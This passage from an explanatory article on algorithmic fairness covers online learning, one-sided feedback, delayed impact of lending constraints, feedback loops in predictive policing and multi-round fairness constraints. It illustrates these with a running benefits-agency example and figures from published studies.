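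Their results for equal average accuracy resemble those of Blum and colleagues. A decision-maker who sees which group each case belongs to can achieve both equal average accuracy and low regret, but one who doesn't generally can't. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, their counterexample applies when the two groups' feature distributions overlap by less than 89%.

The test requires a convex target, meaning that the average of any two acceptable histories must also be acceptable. Equal cumulative FPRs don't meet this requirement. In the two-month example, FPRs were equal within each month but unequal over the two months combined.

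### What relaxing each assumption would gain

The conflict in the two-phase example depends on requiring the algorithm to handle any order of arrival, keep its cumulative FPRs equal, and keep its regret low. Relaxing any one of these requirements can remove the gap.

If claims arrived in random order from a fixed population, the algorithm could soon identify the best predictor and follow it. That predictor has equal FPRs, so the algorithm's FPRs would become equal too. Real claims fall somewhere between this case and an adversarial order, because a recession or a rule change can affect one group more than another.

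A milder shift can still produce a gap. Suppose half of group A's claims are correct throughout, while the share of correct claims in group B rises from 20% in phase 1 to 80% in phase 2. If the second predictor errs on just over 35% of claims, multiplicative weights will still flag everyone at first and switch to the second predictor later, provided the phases are long enough. The FPRs will be about 67.5% in group A and 48% in group B. But if the second predictor errs on only 25% of claims, it is better in both phases, and the gap disappears. So an uneven order produces a gap here only if it changes which predictor is best.

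An agency could also settle for per-round fairness. If the predictors meet that standard, as they do in the two-phase example, so does any algorithm that chooses among them with the same probabilities for both groups in each round. Cumulative equality therefore seems the easiest requirement to give up, provided the agency did not influence when people applied.

If the agency gave up low regret, it could choose one predictor at the start and keep it, but it would risk many extra errors in return for equal FPRs. In the two-phase example, committing to the second predictor gives equal FPRs of about 25% with almost no extra errors. But if every claim after phase 1 had been incorrect, the second predictor would have made about 2,000 errors, while always flagging would have made only 1,000.

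An agency willing to make slightly more errors than the best predictor may still be able to use a fair algorithm, though. The gap guaranteed by the first theorem shrinks by 34 percentage points for each point by which the second predictor's error rate exceeds 25%, so the guarantee disappears at an error rate of about 26.1%. The proof's estimates are loose, so a gap may well remain beyond that point, but the theorem doesn't rule out a fair algorithm there.

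### Algorithms that try to control the gap

Sun, Ramirez and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, gave up the adversarial order and assumed that cases arrive at random. Their fairness-aware version of multiplicative weights, G-FORCE, keeps separate weights for each combination of group and true outcome. With two groups, that makes four sets of weights:

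1. When someone from group A arrives, the algorithm does not yet know the true outcome, so it chooses at random between group A's weights for positives and its weights for negatives.
2. It uses the chosen weights to pick a predictor and follows its advice.
3. Once it learns the outcome, it updates only the weights that match.

The algorithm adjusts the probabilities in the first step to balance a small FPR gap, a small gap in false negative rates and low regret, but it can't always achieve all three. Using the wrong set of weights causes extra errors that may keep accumulating, so the algorithm's regret per case may not shrink to zero. The bound on the FPR gap also includes any unfairness in the original predictors.

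Sun and colleagues compared G-FORCE with separate multiplicative weights for each group on three datasets, using five trained models as the predictors.

| Dataset | Cases | FPR gap, separate weights | FPR gap, G-FORCE | Error rate, separate weights | Error rate, G-FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 24,421 | 5.2 points | 3.5 points | 19.5% | 20.3% |
| COMPAS | 1,584 | 13.9 points | 12.4 points | 33.5% | 34.7% |
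| German credit | 300 | 34.6 points | 31.5 points | 29.9% | 29.8% |

The improvement is clearest in the income data. In the German data, the smaller group included only about 22 negatives, and the difference between the methods was much smaller than the variation between runs. One of the five models had an error rate of 30% on those data, almost the same as G-FORCE's, and no gap in false positive or false negative rates, presumably because it gave everyone the same prediction. These experiments do not test the theorems of Blum and colleagues, because the cases arrived in random order and most of the individual predictors were unfair.

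Other methods train the predictor itself as cases arrive. *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) uses a collection of decision trees with a penalty for unfairness at every branching point. Calculating such a penalty normally requires going back over past cases, but this method stores only running averages for each group. It mainly targets demographic parity, though the paper describes how to extend it to equalised odds. The analysis treats cases as independent draws from one population, so it does not cover cases that arrive in an adversarial order.

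*Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (Zhou, Mareček and Shorten, 2025) studies several fairness measures at once, in decisions such as which political adverts a website should show, where the preferred balance between measures may change over time. Its algorithm subtracts a penalty for each kind of unfairness from a decision's income, and regret is measured on what remains. This regret can be low even when a particular gap is large, because enough income can outweigh the penalty.

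## Learning a fair rule when only flagged people reveal their outcome

Blum and colleagues' algorithms receive feedback after every decision on whether the claim was correct. A real agency usually gets this feedback only for the claims it checks, which computer scientists call one-sided feedback. They call outcomes that depend on earlier decisions selective labels. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) traces the problem to a 2000 paper that named it "apple tasting", because an inspector has to bite an apple to find out whether it is good.

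An agency that checks a claim learns what would have happened under either decision. If it leaves the claim alone, it doesn't learn whether that was a mistake. The problem therefore differs from the more familiar "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, where the player always sees the result of the chosen action but never the results of the others.

### What each decision hides

| Decision that counts as a flag | People whose outcomes become known | Hidden outcomes | FPR among people with known outcomes |
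|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim | Flagged | True and false negatives | 100% |
| Granting a loan | Flagged | True and false negatives | 100% |
| Refusing a loan | Not flagged | True and false positives | 0% |
| Detaining a defendant | Not flagged | True and false positives | 0% |

In the benefits example, the agency's records of checked claims contain 75 false positives from group A, 30 from group B and no true negatives. An auditor using only these records would calculate false positive rates (FPRs) of 75/75 and 30/30, which is 100% in both groups. The measured gap is always zero, even though the true rates are 15% and 3.75%. The measured gap is also zero in bail decisions, because a detained defendant cannot show that release would have been safe. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves the equivalent result for true positive rates (TPRs)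 when acceptance reveals the outcome.

ProPublica could calculate FPRs for Broward County because judges used COMPAS scores only as advice. Many defendants with high scores were released, so the records showed whether they were later arrested. If judges had detained everyone with a medium or high score, ProPublica could not have measured the disparity.

Like demographic parity, two other rival standards are easier to check than equal false positive rates. The agency can calculate positive predictive values from the checked claims alone, and it can calculate Amsterdam's false positive share from those claims and the size of each group.

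### What the agency can still find out

Without further information, the agency can only put limits on its FPRs. It left 625 of group A's claims unchecked. If all of them were correct, the group's FPR would be 75/700, or 10.7%, and if none were, it would be 100%. For group B the limits are 3.4% and 100%, so the agency can't tell which group has the higher rate.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study how well the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy can be determined when only flagged people's outcomes are observed. Without assumptions about which outcomes are missing, they measure fairness by demographic parity and can generally only narrow the range of possible trade-offs. Even so, they can sometimes construct an alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever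 the missing outcomes are.

They can recover the trade-off exactly under two further assumptions. People with the same recorded characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes whether or not those outcomes are observed, and everyone must have some chance of having their outcome observed. A strict threshold violates the second assumption because the agency never checks a claim below 0.8.

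Random checks would fix this. Suppose the agency checks 100 randomly chosen unflagged claims from each group and finds the expected numbers of correct ones, 68 in group A and 91 in group B. It can then estimate, with 95% confidence, that its original rule has an FPR of about 13.5% to 17% in group A and 3.5% to 4% in group B.

But the random checks also burden claimants. If they count as flags, claimants experienced FPRs of 28.6% and 15.1%. For an agency with 100,000 claims from each group, 200 extra checks would add little work, so auditing one existing rule can be easy. Finding a fair rule among many candidates takes more data, especially if every rule the agency tries while searching must also be fair.

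### Starting with everyone

Bechavod and colleagues study this harder task. Claims arrive one at a time from a fixed but unknown population, and the agency has a list of candidate rules that it may mix at random. The probability that it ever uses a rule that isn't γ-fair must be small. Fairness is measured over the whole population, because a rule that looks fair on the outcomes collected so far may be very unfair to everyone else.

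This is hardest at the beginning, when the agency has no data. The only rules it can be sure are fair are those that treat everyone alike. Of these, checking every claim provides the most information, so the algorithm starts there:

1. Check every claim for an opening phase.
2. Use the results to estimate the FPR gap of every candidate rule. This is possible because the agency now knows the outcomes even of claims that a candidate would have left alone.
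3. Keep the mixtures of two rules whose estimated gap is at most γ plus an allowance for sampling error.
4. For the remaining claims, use a contextual bandit algorithm to choose among these mixtures. Such an algorithm uses the details of each claim, mostly follows the mixtures that have performed best and occasionally tries others.

Mixing two rules is enough to reach the lowest error rate within the permitted range of FPR gaps. If each rule is a point on a plot of error rate against FPR gap, mixtures can reach any point in the smallest convex polygon containing them all. The lowest permitted point is always on an edge of this polygon, and each edge connects two rules.

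The fourth step seems to require knowing the errors on unchecked claims. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by changing how they count errors:

| Decision | Claim incorrect | Claim correct |
|---|---|---|
| Check: usual cost | 0 | 1 |
| Leave alone: usual cost | 1 | 0 |
| Check: adjusted cost | 0 | 2 |
| Leave alone: adjusted cost | 1 | 1 |

The adjustment adds one unit of loss for every correct claim, whatever the agency does with it. This raises every rule's total loss by the same amount, so the ranking of the rules doesn't change. Leaving a claim alone now always results in a loss of one unit, so the agency can record that loss without learning whether the claim was correct.

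The algorithm also has to keep a small chance of either decision on every claim, or it would stop learning about some of them. It does this by occasionally using the rule that checks everyone or the rule that checks no one. Both rules give every group the same false positive rate, so the extra exploration doesn't break the constraint.

### The price of a smaller gap

Regret here means the extra errors compared with the best γ-fair mixture of the candidate rules, so it excludes any accuracy lost because of the fairness constraint itself. Over T claims, the algorithm's regret is roughly T^(2α), and the FPR gap can exceed γ by roughly T^(−α). The agency can choose any α from 1/4 to 1/2 by changing the length of the opening phase. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million claims would give these figures:

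| α | Regret | Extra errors per 1,000 claims | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 point |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 points |

The last row is useless in practice, since it allows an error on every claim. It corresponds to an opening phase that never ends.

In each row the regret is about 1 divided by the square of the excess gap, so halving the excess gap leads to about four times as many errors. This is because doubling the precision of an estimate takes four times as much data. Allowing a gap above 3.2 points would not reduce the regret much further, because the agency would still need to learn which rule is most accurate.

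These figures show only how the loss from learning grows, so they don't predict its size for a particular agency. To estimate one rule's FPR gap to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence and FPRs near 15%, an agency needs about 10,000 correct claims from each group. Only half of group A's claims are correct, so if the groups are the same size, the opening phase would have to cover about 40,000 claims. Comparing many rules would take more claims.

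The formal guarantee is weaker still. In one step of the proof, the estimate of a rule's regret per claim can be off by as much as 1,000 times a logarithm, divided by the square root of the number of claims so far. This margin is above 30 after a million claims, although no rule can make more than one error per claim, and it falls below 1 only after more than a billion claims.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the trade-off

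Bechavod and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Their proof uses two nearly identical populations and four rules. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the rules perform as follows.

| Rule | Error rate, population 1 | FPR gap, population 1 | Error rate, population 2 | FPR gap, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Check no one | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
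| Rule 1 | 25% | 4 points | 23% | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 23% | 0 | 25% | 4 points |

In each population the most accurate rule is also perfectly fair, so an agency that knew which population it faced would lose no accuracy by being fair. An agency that doesn't know can't use either rule more than a quarter of the time, because rule 1 would then push the gap above 1 point in population 1, and rule 2 would do the same in population 2. It therefore has to spend about half its time checking everyone or no one, which produces twice as many errors.

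This continues until the agency has enough evidence to tell the populations apart. The smaller the tolerance, the more alike the two populations are, and the number of claims the agency needs grows as 1 over the square of the tolerance. The upper bound has the same relationship between regret and the excess gap.

However, the constants differ enormously. At a tolerance of 1 point, the proof guarantees that the populations are indistinguishable for only 1/32 of a claim, so it guarantees nothing in practice. A standard statistical calculation suggests that an agency that checked everyone would need between 1,000 and 2,000 claims to distinguish them with 95% confidence, and would make a few hundred extra errors while doing so. The theorem establishes that the number of extra errors must rise steeply as the tolerance shrinks, but it may be modest at tolerances that agencies would use.

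### Who pays for the opening phase

Checking everyone satisfies the constraint perfectly, but it is also the heaviest burden the agency could impose. If the opening phase covers 5,000 claims from each group, 6,500 people with correct claims face a needless check, compared with 525 under the original threshold of 0.8. The constraint only compares the groups' FPRs, so it does not measure how much worse off both groups are, or the burden early applicants bear to make decisions more accurate for later ones.

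The agency also has too few staff to check every claim. It could instead check a random 10% of claims for ten times as long. This would give it the same amount of data and the same expected number of needless checks, without singling out the earliest applicants. But it would miss 90% of the incorrect claims during that time, or about 31,500.

Somebody has to supply the missing outcomes, and it is arguably fairer to collect them from everyone than from whichever group the agency already suspects. That is a good reason to explore both groups, but it doesn't justify the length of the opening phase. The right length depends on how much harm a check does, which the error count doesn't measure.

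In other settings, the harm falls on different people. For bail, releasing a defendant reveals the outcome, so the court releases every defendant in the opening phase. No one is wrongly detained, but other people may become victims of crimes that detention would have prevented. A lender would have to approve every application and absorb the losses from defaults.

### Exploring a little at a time

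Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object that a bank is unlikely to accept huge losses in its first years to gather information. Their method explores in every round but limits how many of the positive decisions can be mistakes. It divides cases into a familiar region, with enough observed outcomes to make a trained model reliable, and an unfamiliar one, from which it selects a few people at random.

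Suppose the benefits agency wants at most 25% of its checks to be needless. Under its existing rule, it makes 525 checks, of which 105 (20%) are needless. It can then add 35 exploratory checks. Even if all 35 claims are correct, 140 of the 560 checks are needless, which is exactly 25%. The familiar region grows as the agency learns about more kinds of claim. The agency can also explore more in groups that are poorly covered in its records.

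The limit applies to the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus the positive predictive value, so it does not equalise FPRs.

Keswani and colleagues tested their method on income data for about 251,000 Californians. They started with records that heavily over-represented high earners, then processed the rest in batches. A correct positive decision earned 200 units and a false positive cost 500. The four versions of their method earned between 71,500 and 74,700 units per batch, while an ideal model trained on a representative sample earned 75,700. Three earlier exploration methods did much worse, and two of them lost money. The gap in true positive rates between Black and white people was 6 to 8 percentage points with their method and 12 with the ideal model.

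Exploration seems to have contributed less than these comparisons suggest. A model that never deliberately explored, but had to meet the false discovery limit and a fairness constraint, earned 71,100 units, which was within the normal variation between runs. The study doesn't report FPR gaps or test Bechavod and colleagues' algorithm, so it doesn't show which approach equalises FPRs better.

### Refusing to return an uncertified rule

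An agency might prefer not to experiment on claimants. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, an algorithm that learns from records of past decisions. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising rule and the rest to test it. If the test can't show with the required confidence that the rule meets the user's definition of fairness, it returns no rule.

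Equal FPRs are one of the definitions it accepts, but certifying a rule can take a lot of data. Suppose a rule's true gap is 2 percentage points and the agency wants 95% confidence that it is below 5. The estimated rate in each group must then be accurate to within about 1.5 points. With Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, this takes nearly 10,000 correct claims from each group. If the agency treats sampling errors as normally distributed and both FPRs are near 15%, about 2,800 per group are enough.

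Returning no rule protects people from a new unfair rule but leaves in place the old practice, which may be worse. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) also argues that Metevier and colleagues' approach is hard to use on large, complex datasets and may reduce performance.

One-sided feedback is a more basic problem because the guarantee for equal FPRs assumes that the user can already estimate each group's FPR without bias. If the old rule never checked certain claims, testing on its records cannot reveal their outcomes.

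### Filling in the missing outcomes

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes and treat the predictions as data, which statisticians call imputation. Valdrighi and colleagues show that imputation can hide unfairness. The measured rates are off by the share of people whose outcomes are missing, multiplied by the average prediction error for those people.

They derive formulas for three standards, including equal TPRs, but not for equal FPRs. When the flag prevents the outcome from appearing, as in refusing a loan or detaining a defendant, swapping the labels turns their TPR formula into one for FPRs. For checks, which reveal the outcome, the same reasoning gives

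measured FPR = true FPR × (1 + u × e / m)

Here u is the share of the group's claims that nobody checked, and m is the share of all the group's claims that the agency counts as correct, including those it only predicts to be correct. The prediction error e is the share of unchecked claims predicted to be incorrect minus the share that really are. The agency knows the number of false positives exactly, so the distortion in its false positive rate comes entirely from the denominator. The agency divides by m, but the true share of correct claims is m + u × e.

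Suppose the agency records every unchecked claim as correct. In group A, 62.5% of claims are unchecked and 32% of those are incorrect, so u × e is −0.2 and m is 0.7. The measured FPR is 10.7%, while the true FPR is 15%. In group B, the measured FPR is 3.4% and the true FPR is 3.75%. The measured gap between the groups is 7.3 percentage points, smaller than the true gap of 11.25, because the agency misses more incorrect claims in group A.

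Training a rule to reduce the measured gap can make this worse, since the rule may exploit the prediction errors instead of treating people more equally. For two of their standards, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within a limit if the measured gap and the distortion are each within half that limit. The condition for equal TPRs is stricter. An agency can reduce the distortion by predicting better or by exploring more, which leaves fewer people's outcomes unknown.

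The SELLF algorithm estimates the prediction errors among rejected people by giving more weight to accepted people who resemble them. It also penalises rules that separate accepted and rejected people too sharply, because such rules leave few comparable cases to learn from.

They tested SELLF in simulations where each decision could also affect people's later characteristics. In a lending simulation based on American credit scores, a lender that maximised its income had a TPR gap of 38 percentage points between Black and white applicants, and therefore the same gap in how often it refused people able to repay. Three existing fairness algorithms had gaps of 30 to 41 points. They measured the gap only among accepted applicants, where it was always zero, so they had nothing to correct.

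SELLF reduced the gap to 3 points, compared with 5 for one of the existing algorithms when it could see every outcome. But SELLF gained about 60% less money than the lender that maximised income. All the lenders started with 1,000 units, and SELLF finished with 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the income-maximising lender. In a simulation of admissions to a Brazilian exam preparation course, the gap fell from 27 points to 4 with a much smaller loss.

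In a bail simulation with the COMPAS data, a version of SELLF and one of the existing algorithms eliminated the gap in wrongful detention by jailing everyone. Standard SELLF had a gap of 4 points, compared with 9 for the algorithm that ignored fairness, so there was less room for improvement than in lending. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm only once and repeated only the evaluation, so the reported variation doesn't include differences between training runs.

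### Asking people to judge fairness

Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should be treated similarly, avoids part of the problem because it compares decisions rather than outcomes. Bechavod and Roth use panels of human auditors who look at a group of cases and report any pair that the rule treats too differently. The auditors don't need to know which claims are correct. The designer chooses how many auditors must object, from one to the whole panel.

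The algorithm still learns about its errors only from people who receive the positive decision, but Bechavod and Roth prove that it can keep both regret and fairness violations low over time, even if an adversary chooses the cases and the panels. The result doesn't guarantee equal FPRs, and it depends on the auditors' judgement of who is similar. Two auditors who disagree about whether a missing payslip matters will report different violations, and the true outcomes may never show which was right.

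## When decisions change the people who are judged next

Most of the learning methods above assume that the same kinds of people keep arriving whatever the agency decides. In practice, a loan or a jail term can change what someone is able to do later, and inspections determine which offences enter the records used to set the next rule. People who know the rule may also change their behaviour in response. Equal false positive rates (FPRs) can help or do harm, depending on which of these effects occurs.

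### Loans that raise or lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans affect borrowers' credit scores. In their experiment, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. People whom the bank refuses keep the same score. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

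75p − 150(1 − p)

A borrower gains from a loan on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs a higher chance, 80%, to break even. A loan to a borrower with a 70% chance of repaying therefore loses the bank money on average, though the borrower gains an average of 7.5 points. A borrower with a 50% chance loses an average of 37.5 points.

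If the bank approves a group's applicants in order, starting with the safest, the group's average score rises until the bank reaches people with a two-thirds chance of repaying. Further approvals lower the average and can leave it below where it was before the bank lent anything, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. A bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm in this model because it stops lending before that point, but a fairness constraint can make it approve riskier applicants.

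Liu and colleagues studied demographic parity and equal true positive rates (TPRs), with a loan as the positive decision. Their TPR results apply directly to equal false positive rates in refusing loans once the labels are swapped. Their proofs also extend to other constraints of the same mathematical form, which appear to include equalising the share of defaulters who get loans.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applied its lending model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, but only for Black and white borrowers. Demographic parity made the bank lend so much to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal true positive rates changed that average by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost the bank ten times the profit on a repaid loan, neither constraint lowered the average score.

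Liu and colleagues proved, however, that requiring equal TPRs can cause active harm in some populations, and that in others it leads the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. For example, suppose 20 of 100 applicants in a disadvantaged group have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 80 have a 5% chance. In a second group of 100, 60 have an 85% chance and 40 have a 60% chance. A bank that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment lends to the 20 and the 60. These loans reach 83% of the people who would repay in the disadvantaged group and 68% in the other. The cheapest way to equalise these shares is to turn away three or four of the disadvantaged group's 20 best applicants.

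The constraints do better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because without them it then lends the group too little. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the constraints and maximising the group's score gain directly, within a limit on lost profit. That requires a reliable model of how loans affect scores.

Equalising the FPRs of benefit checks could also have good or bad delayed effects. The best rule with equal FPRs added 131 checks in group B, and about 41 of them found a mistake. Suppose half of those 41 claimants learn from the correction, and the delayed payment disrupts the lives of one in ten of the other 90 enough that they make a mistake in their next claim. Group B then submits about 12 fewer incorrect claims next time. If the delay instead causes half of the 90 to make a mistake, group B submits about 24 more.

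Alexander D'Amour and other Google researchers extended the lending model to many rounds, in simulations that Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. A bank that equalised TPRs in every round gave the disadvantaged group many more loans than a profit-maximising bank did, but the gap in credit scores widened. Whether the constraint helped therefore depends on how much a loan is worth to someone whose credit it may damage. Although TPRs were equal in each round, they differed over the whole simulation, for the same reason that FPRs diverged in the two-month example.

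People can also stop applying. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates borrowers who leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how a lender treats their peers. A measured improvement may then reflect only a change in who still applies. If 50 of the 75 people in group A who face needless checks stopped claiming, the group's FPR would drop from 15% to 5.6% under the same rule.

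### Inspections that seem to confirm themselves

Suppose two groups, A and B, each submit 1,000 claims a month, and 20% of each group's claims are incorrect. The agency checks 500 claims. It divides the checks between the groups in proportion to the errors it has recorded in each so far, and picks claims at random within each group. For historical reasons, 60% of the recorded errors come from group A.

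| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks this month | 300 | 200 |
| Incorrect claims found | 60 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |

The new records have the same 60:40 split as the old ones, so the agency has no reason to change. It will keep checking group A more often, even though the groups are identical.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process for police patrols. Each day an officer visits one of two areas, with a probability equal to that area's share of recorded crimes, and adds any crime discovered there to the records. If the areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a random level, whose likely range depends on the starting records. With 60 and 40 crimes on record at the start, the first area's long-run share has a 95% chance of being between about 50% and 70%. Continuing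 the patrols does not correct the records to reflect the equal crime rates.

If the crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. The table shows how the process unfolds on average when an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 20% of visits to the second.

| Patrols so far | Recorded crimes, first area | Recorded crimes, second area | Second area's share |
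|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,250 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 24,000 | 450 | 4,050 | 90% |
| 2.5 million | 4,950 | 490,050 | 99% |

A share of 67% would match the crime rates, but the process continues past it. It can also be extremely slow. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second area would need about 1.4 million patrols to reach even a two-thirds share, so a police force may never get near the extreme outcome the theorem predicts.

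Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If reports match the true crime rates and have the same weight as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second area 73% of patrols in the long run when the rates are 10% and 20%. When the rates are 10% and 11%, it gives the second area 53.6%, close to the 52.4% that would match the crime rates. They also show how to remove the loop by correcting the data before the system learns from it, so that a discovery has less weight if it comes from an area that officers visit more often.

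Equal FPRs would stop the feedback loop at the benefits agency. The agency would have to check 250 claims in each group, and it would find about 50 errors in each. If the groups' base rates did differ, equal FPRs would reveal that too, because random checks on the same share of each group find errors in proportion to how common they are. This depends on the checks being random. If the agency selects claims by risk score, equal FPRs don't guarantee that its records will represent the two groups accurately.

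### What people gain by following the rules

Claimants have some choice about how carefully they fill in a form. In the original benefits example, the agency checks 60% of incorrect claims in both groups, but it checks 15% of correct claims in group A and 3.75% in group B. Filing correctly therefore lowers the chance of a check by 45 percentage points in group A and 56.25 in group B, so people in group A have less to gain from taking care.

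*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) bases a model of crime on this difference, TPR − FPR. In the model, people offend if their gain over an honest alternative, divided by the penalty, is at least TPR − FPR. Groups may have different base rates because their members have different opportunities, such as access to legal work.

If both error rates are the same in two groups, the incentive to obey the law is the same too, but equal FPRs alone are not enough. With the separate thresholds that gave both groups an FPR of 15%, the incentive was 45 points in group A and about 66 in group B. When the agency lost group A's files, both FPRs were 3.75%, but the incentive was 11 points in group A and 56 in group B.

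Jung and colleagues proved that a court that only wants to minimise crime will choose equal error rates, provided that guilty people produce the same pattern of evidence in each group and so do innocent people:

1. Crime in each group falls as TPR − FPR rises, so the court makes this difference as large as it can in each group.
2. Convicting on a particular kind of evidence increases the difference only if that evidence is more common among guilty people than among innocent ones.
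3. If the patterns of evidence are the same in both groups, the same kinds of evidence pass this test in both. The court therefore applies one standard of evidence, which produces the same FPR and TPR in each group.

This argument doesn't depend on base rates, but they do affect a single risk threshold like the one that maximises immediate utility in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' analysis. The next table shows the probability of guilt, given the evidence, in two groups with base rates of 20% and 80%.

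| Evidence | Share of guilty people | Share of innocent people | Risk, base rate 20% | Risk, base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 10% | 56% | 95% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 27% | 86% |
| Weak | 20% | 70% | 7% | 53% |

A court that convicts everyone whose risk is above 50% needs strong evidence to convict in the first group, where the incentive to obey the law is 50% − 10%, or 40 points. It convicts everyone in the second group, so nobody there has any reason to obey. A court that minimises crime convicts on strong or medium evidence in both groups, which creates an incentive of 80% − 30%, or 50 points, in each.

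It also convicts 30% of innocent people. The court in the theorem considers that harm only through its effect on crime, so the equal FPRs in this model can be very high. The theorem also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it rationally, and that the court commits to it in advance.

The assumption about evidence can also fail. Jung and colleagues show that if the patterns differ between groups, the crime-minimising rule may not satisfy any of the usual standards. They differ in the benefits example, where 83% of group B's correct claims score 0.05 and none of group A's do. The agency can create an incentive of at most 45 points in group A and about 66 in group B, so a rule that reaches both maximums cannot have both equal FPRs and equal TPRs.

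Jung and colleagues also consider a court that sees only the people whom police inspect. The court's best rule equalises false positive rates among those people. If police inspect 20% of innocent people in one group and 5% in another, and the court convicts 10% of the innocent people it sees from each group, it wrongly convicts 2% of all innocent people in the first group and 0.5% in the second, a gap that would not appear in the court's own data.

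### Making base rates equal

The conflict between equal error rates and equal positive predictive values (PPVs) arises because base rates differ. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that an institution can escape it by changing how people behave. Their method has two steps:

1. Randomise some decisions so that both groups have the same FPR and TPR.
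2. Adjust the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is with the favourable decision than with the unfavourable one, until the same share of each group complies with the rules.

In one example, everyone in group Y needs one more unit of incentive to comply than their counterpart in group X. With no incentive, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y comply. Raising the stakes for group Y alone brings its compliance up to 50%. The base rates and error rates then match, so the positive predictive values do too.

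The drawback is that the same decision now has different consequences for the two groups. If the stakes are a reward, the disadvantaged group receives a larger one, as it might from a means-tested benefit, but if they are a fine, it pays more for the same violation. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but few people would consider them equally fair.

Sometimes the institution can equalize compliance while keeping the stakes equal. If compliance costs average zero in group X and one unit in group Y but vary twice as much in group X, strong enough incentives bring both groups to 84% compliance. In another of Penn and Patty's examples, equal stakes equalize compliance only if the institution punishes it, which brings both groups down to 16%, although 50% of one group and 84% of the other would have complied with no incentive. If compliance is costlier throughout one group, as in the first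 example, equal stakes can't equalize compliance.

These results apply only to behaviour that people can still change, so they do not help a court that bases its scores on past convictions. An institution would also have to know how strongly each group responds to incentives. Penn and Patty do not recommend their method for any particular use.

### Constraints over many rounds

An agency that expects its decisions to affect later claims can model the sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state describes the current situation, such as how many claims each group has at each risk score. The action is the decision rule the agency chooses for the month. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action, and the reward is the utility of each round. The agency looks for a policy, a way of choosing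 an action in each state, that maximises its expected total reward.

One way to include fairness is to limit the gap in every round t:

|FPR of group A in round t − FPR of group B in round t| ≤ γ

Another is to limit a discounted total, in which later gaps count for less:

|gap₁| + δ|gap₂| + δ²|gap₃| + … ≤ limit

The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a gap of 10 percentage points every month has a discounted total of 100 points. So does a gap of 20 points for about six and a half months with none afterwards. The discounted form therefore lets the agency accept more unfairness now in return for less later. It also gives a gap two years away only 8% of the weight of a gap today, which is hard to justify to the people who will apply then.

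Reinforcement learning algorithms search for a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Valdrighi and colleagues limit the gap at every step, so that a policy can steer the population towards states where fairness requires less sacrifice in performance. They class Yin and colleagues' (2023) method among those that minimise accumulated disparity, and Xu and colleagues' (2024) among those that use a discounted measure. Yin and colleagues offer the stronger guarantee, proving that both accumulated loss and accumulated unfairness are likely to stay within bounds.

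Xu and colleagues compare long-term benefit rates, which divide a group's discounted total of good decisions by its discounted total of people who should have received one. The equivalent for false positives is a discounted cumulative FPR. The agency in the two-month example would fail this test even though its groups had equal FPRs in both months. All three teams tested their methods on simulated populations, some of which drew on real data.

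Other methods target the delayed effect directly. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes algorithms that first learn from past data, then estimate a decision's delayed impact by reweighting later outcomes and include that estimate in the reward. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, a classification algorithm that limits the probability of returning a rule with an unfair delayed impact. With enough data, and under mild assumptions, it finds a fair rule if one exists. ELF addresses the harms in Liu and colleagues' model more directly than equalising FPRs does, but the user needs evidence of what happened to people after earlier decisions.

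### Whether fairness costs less in the long run

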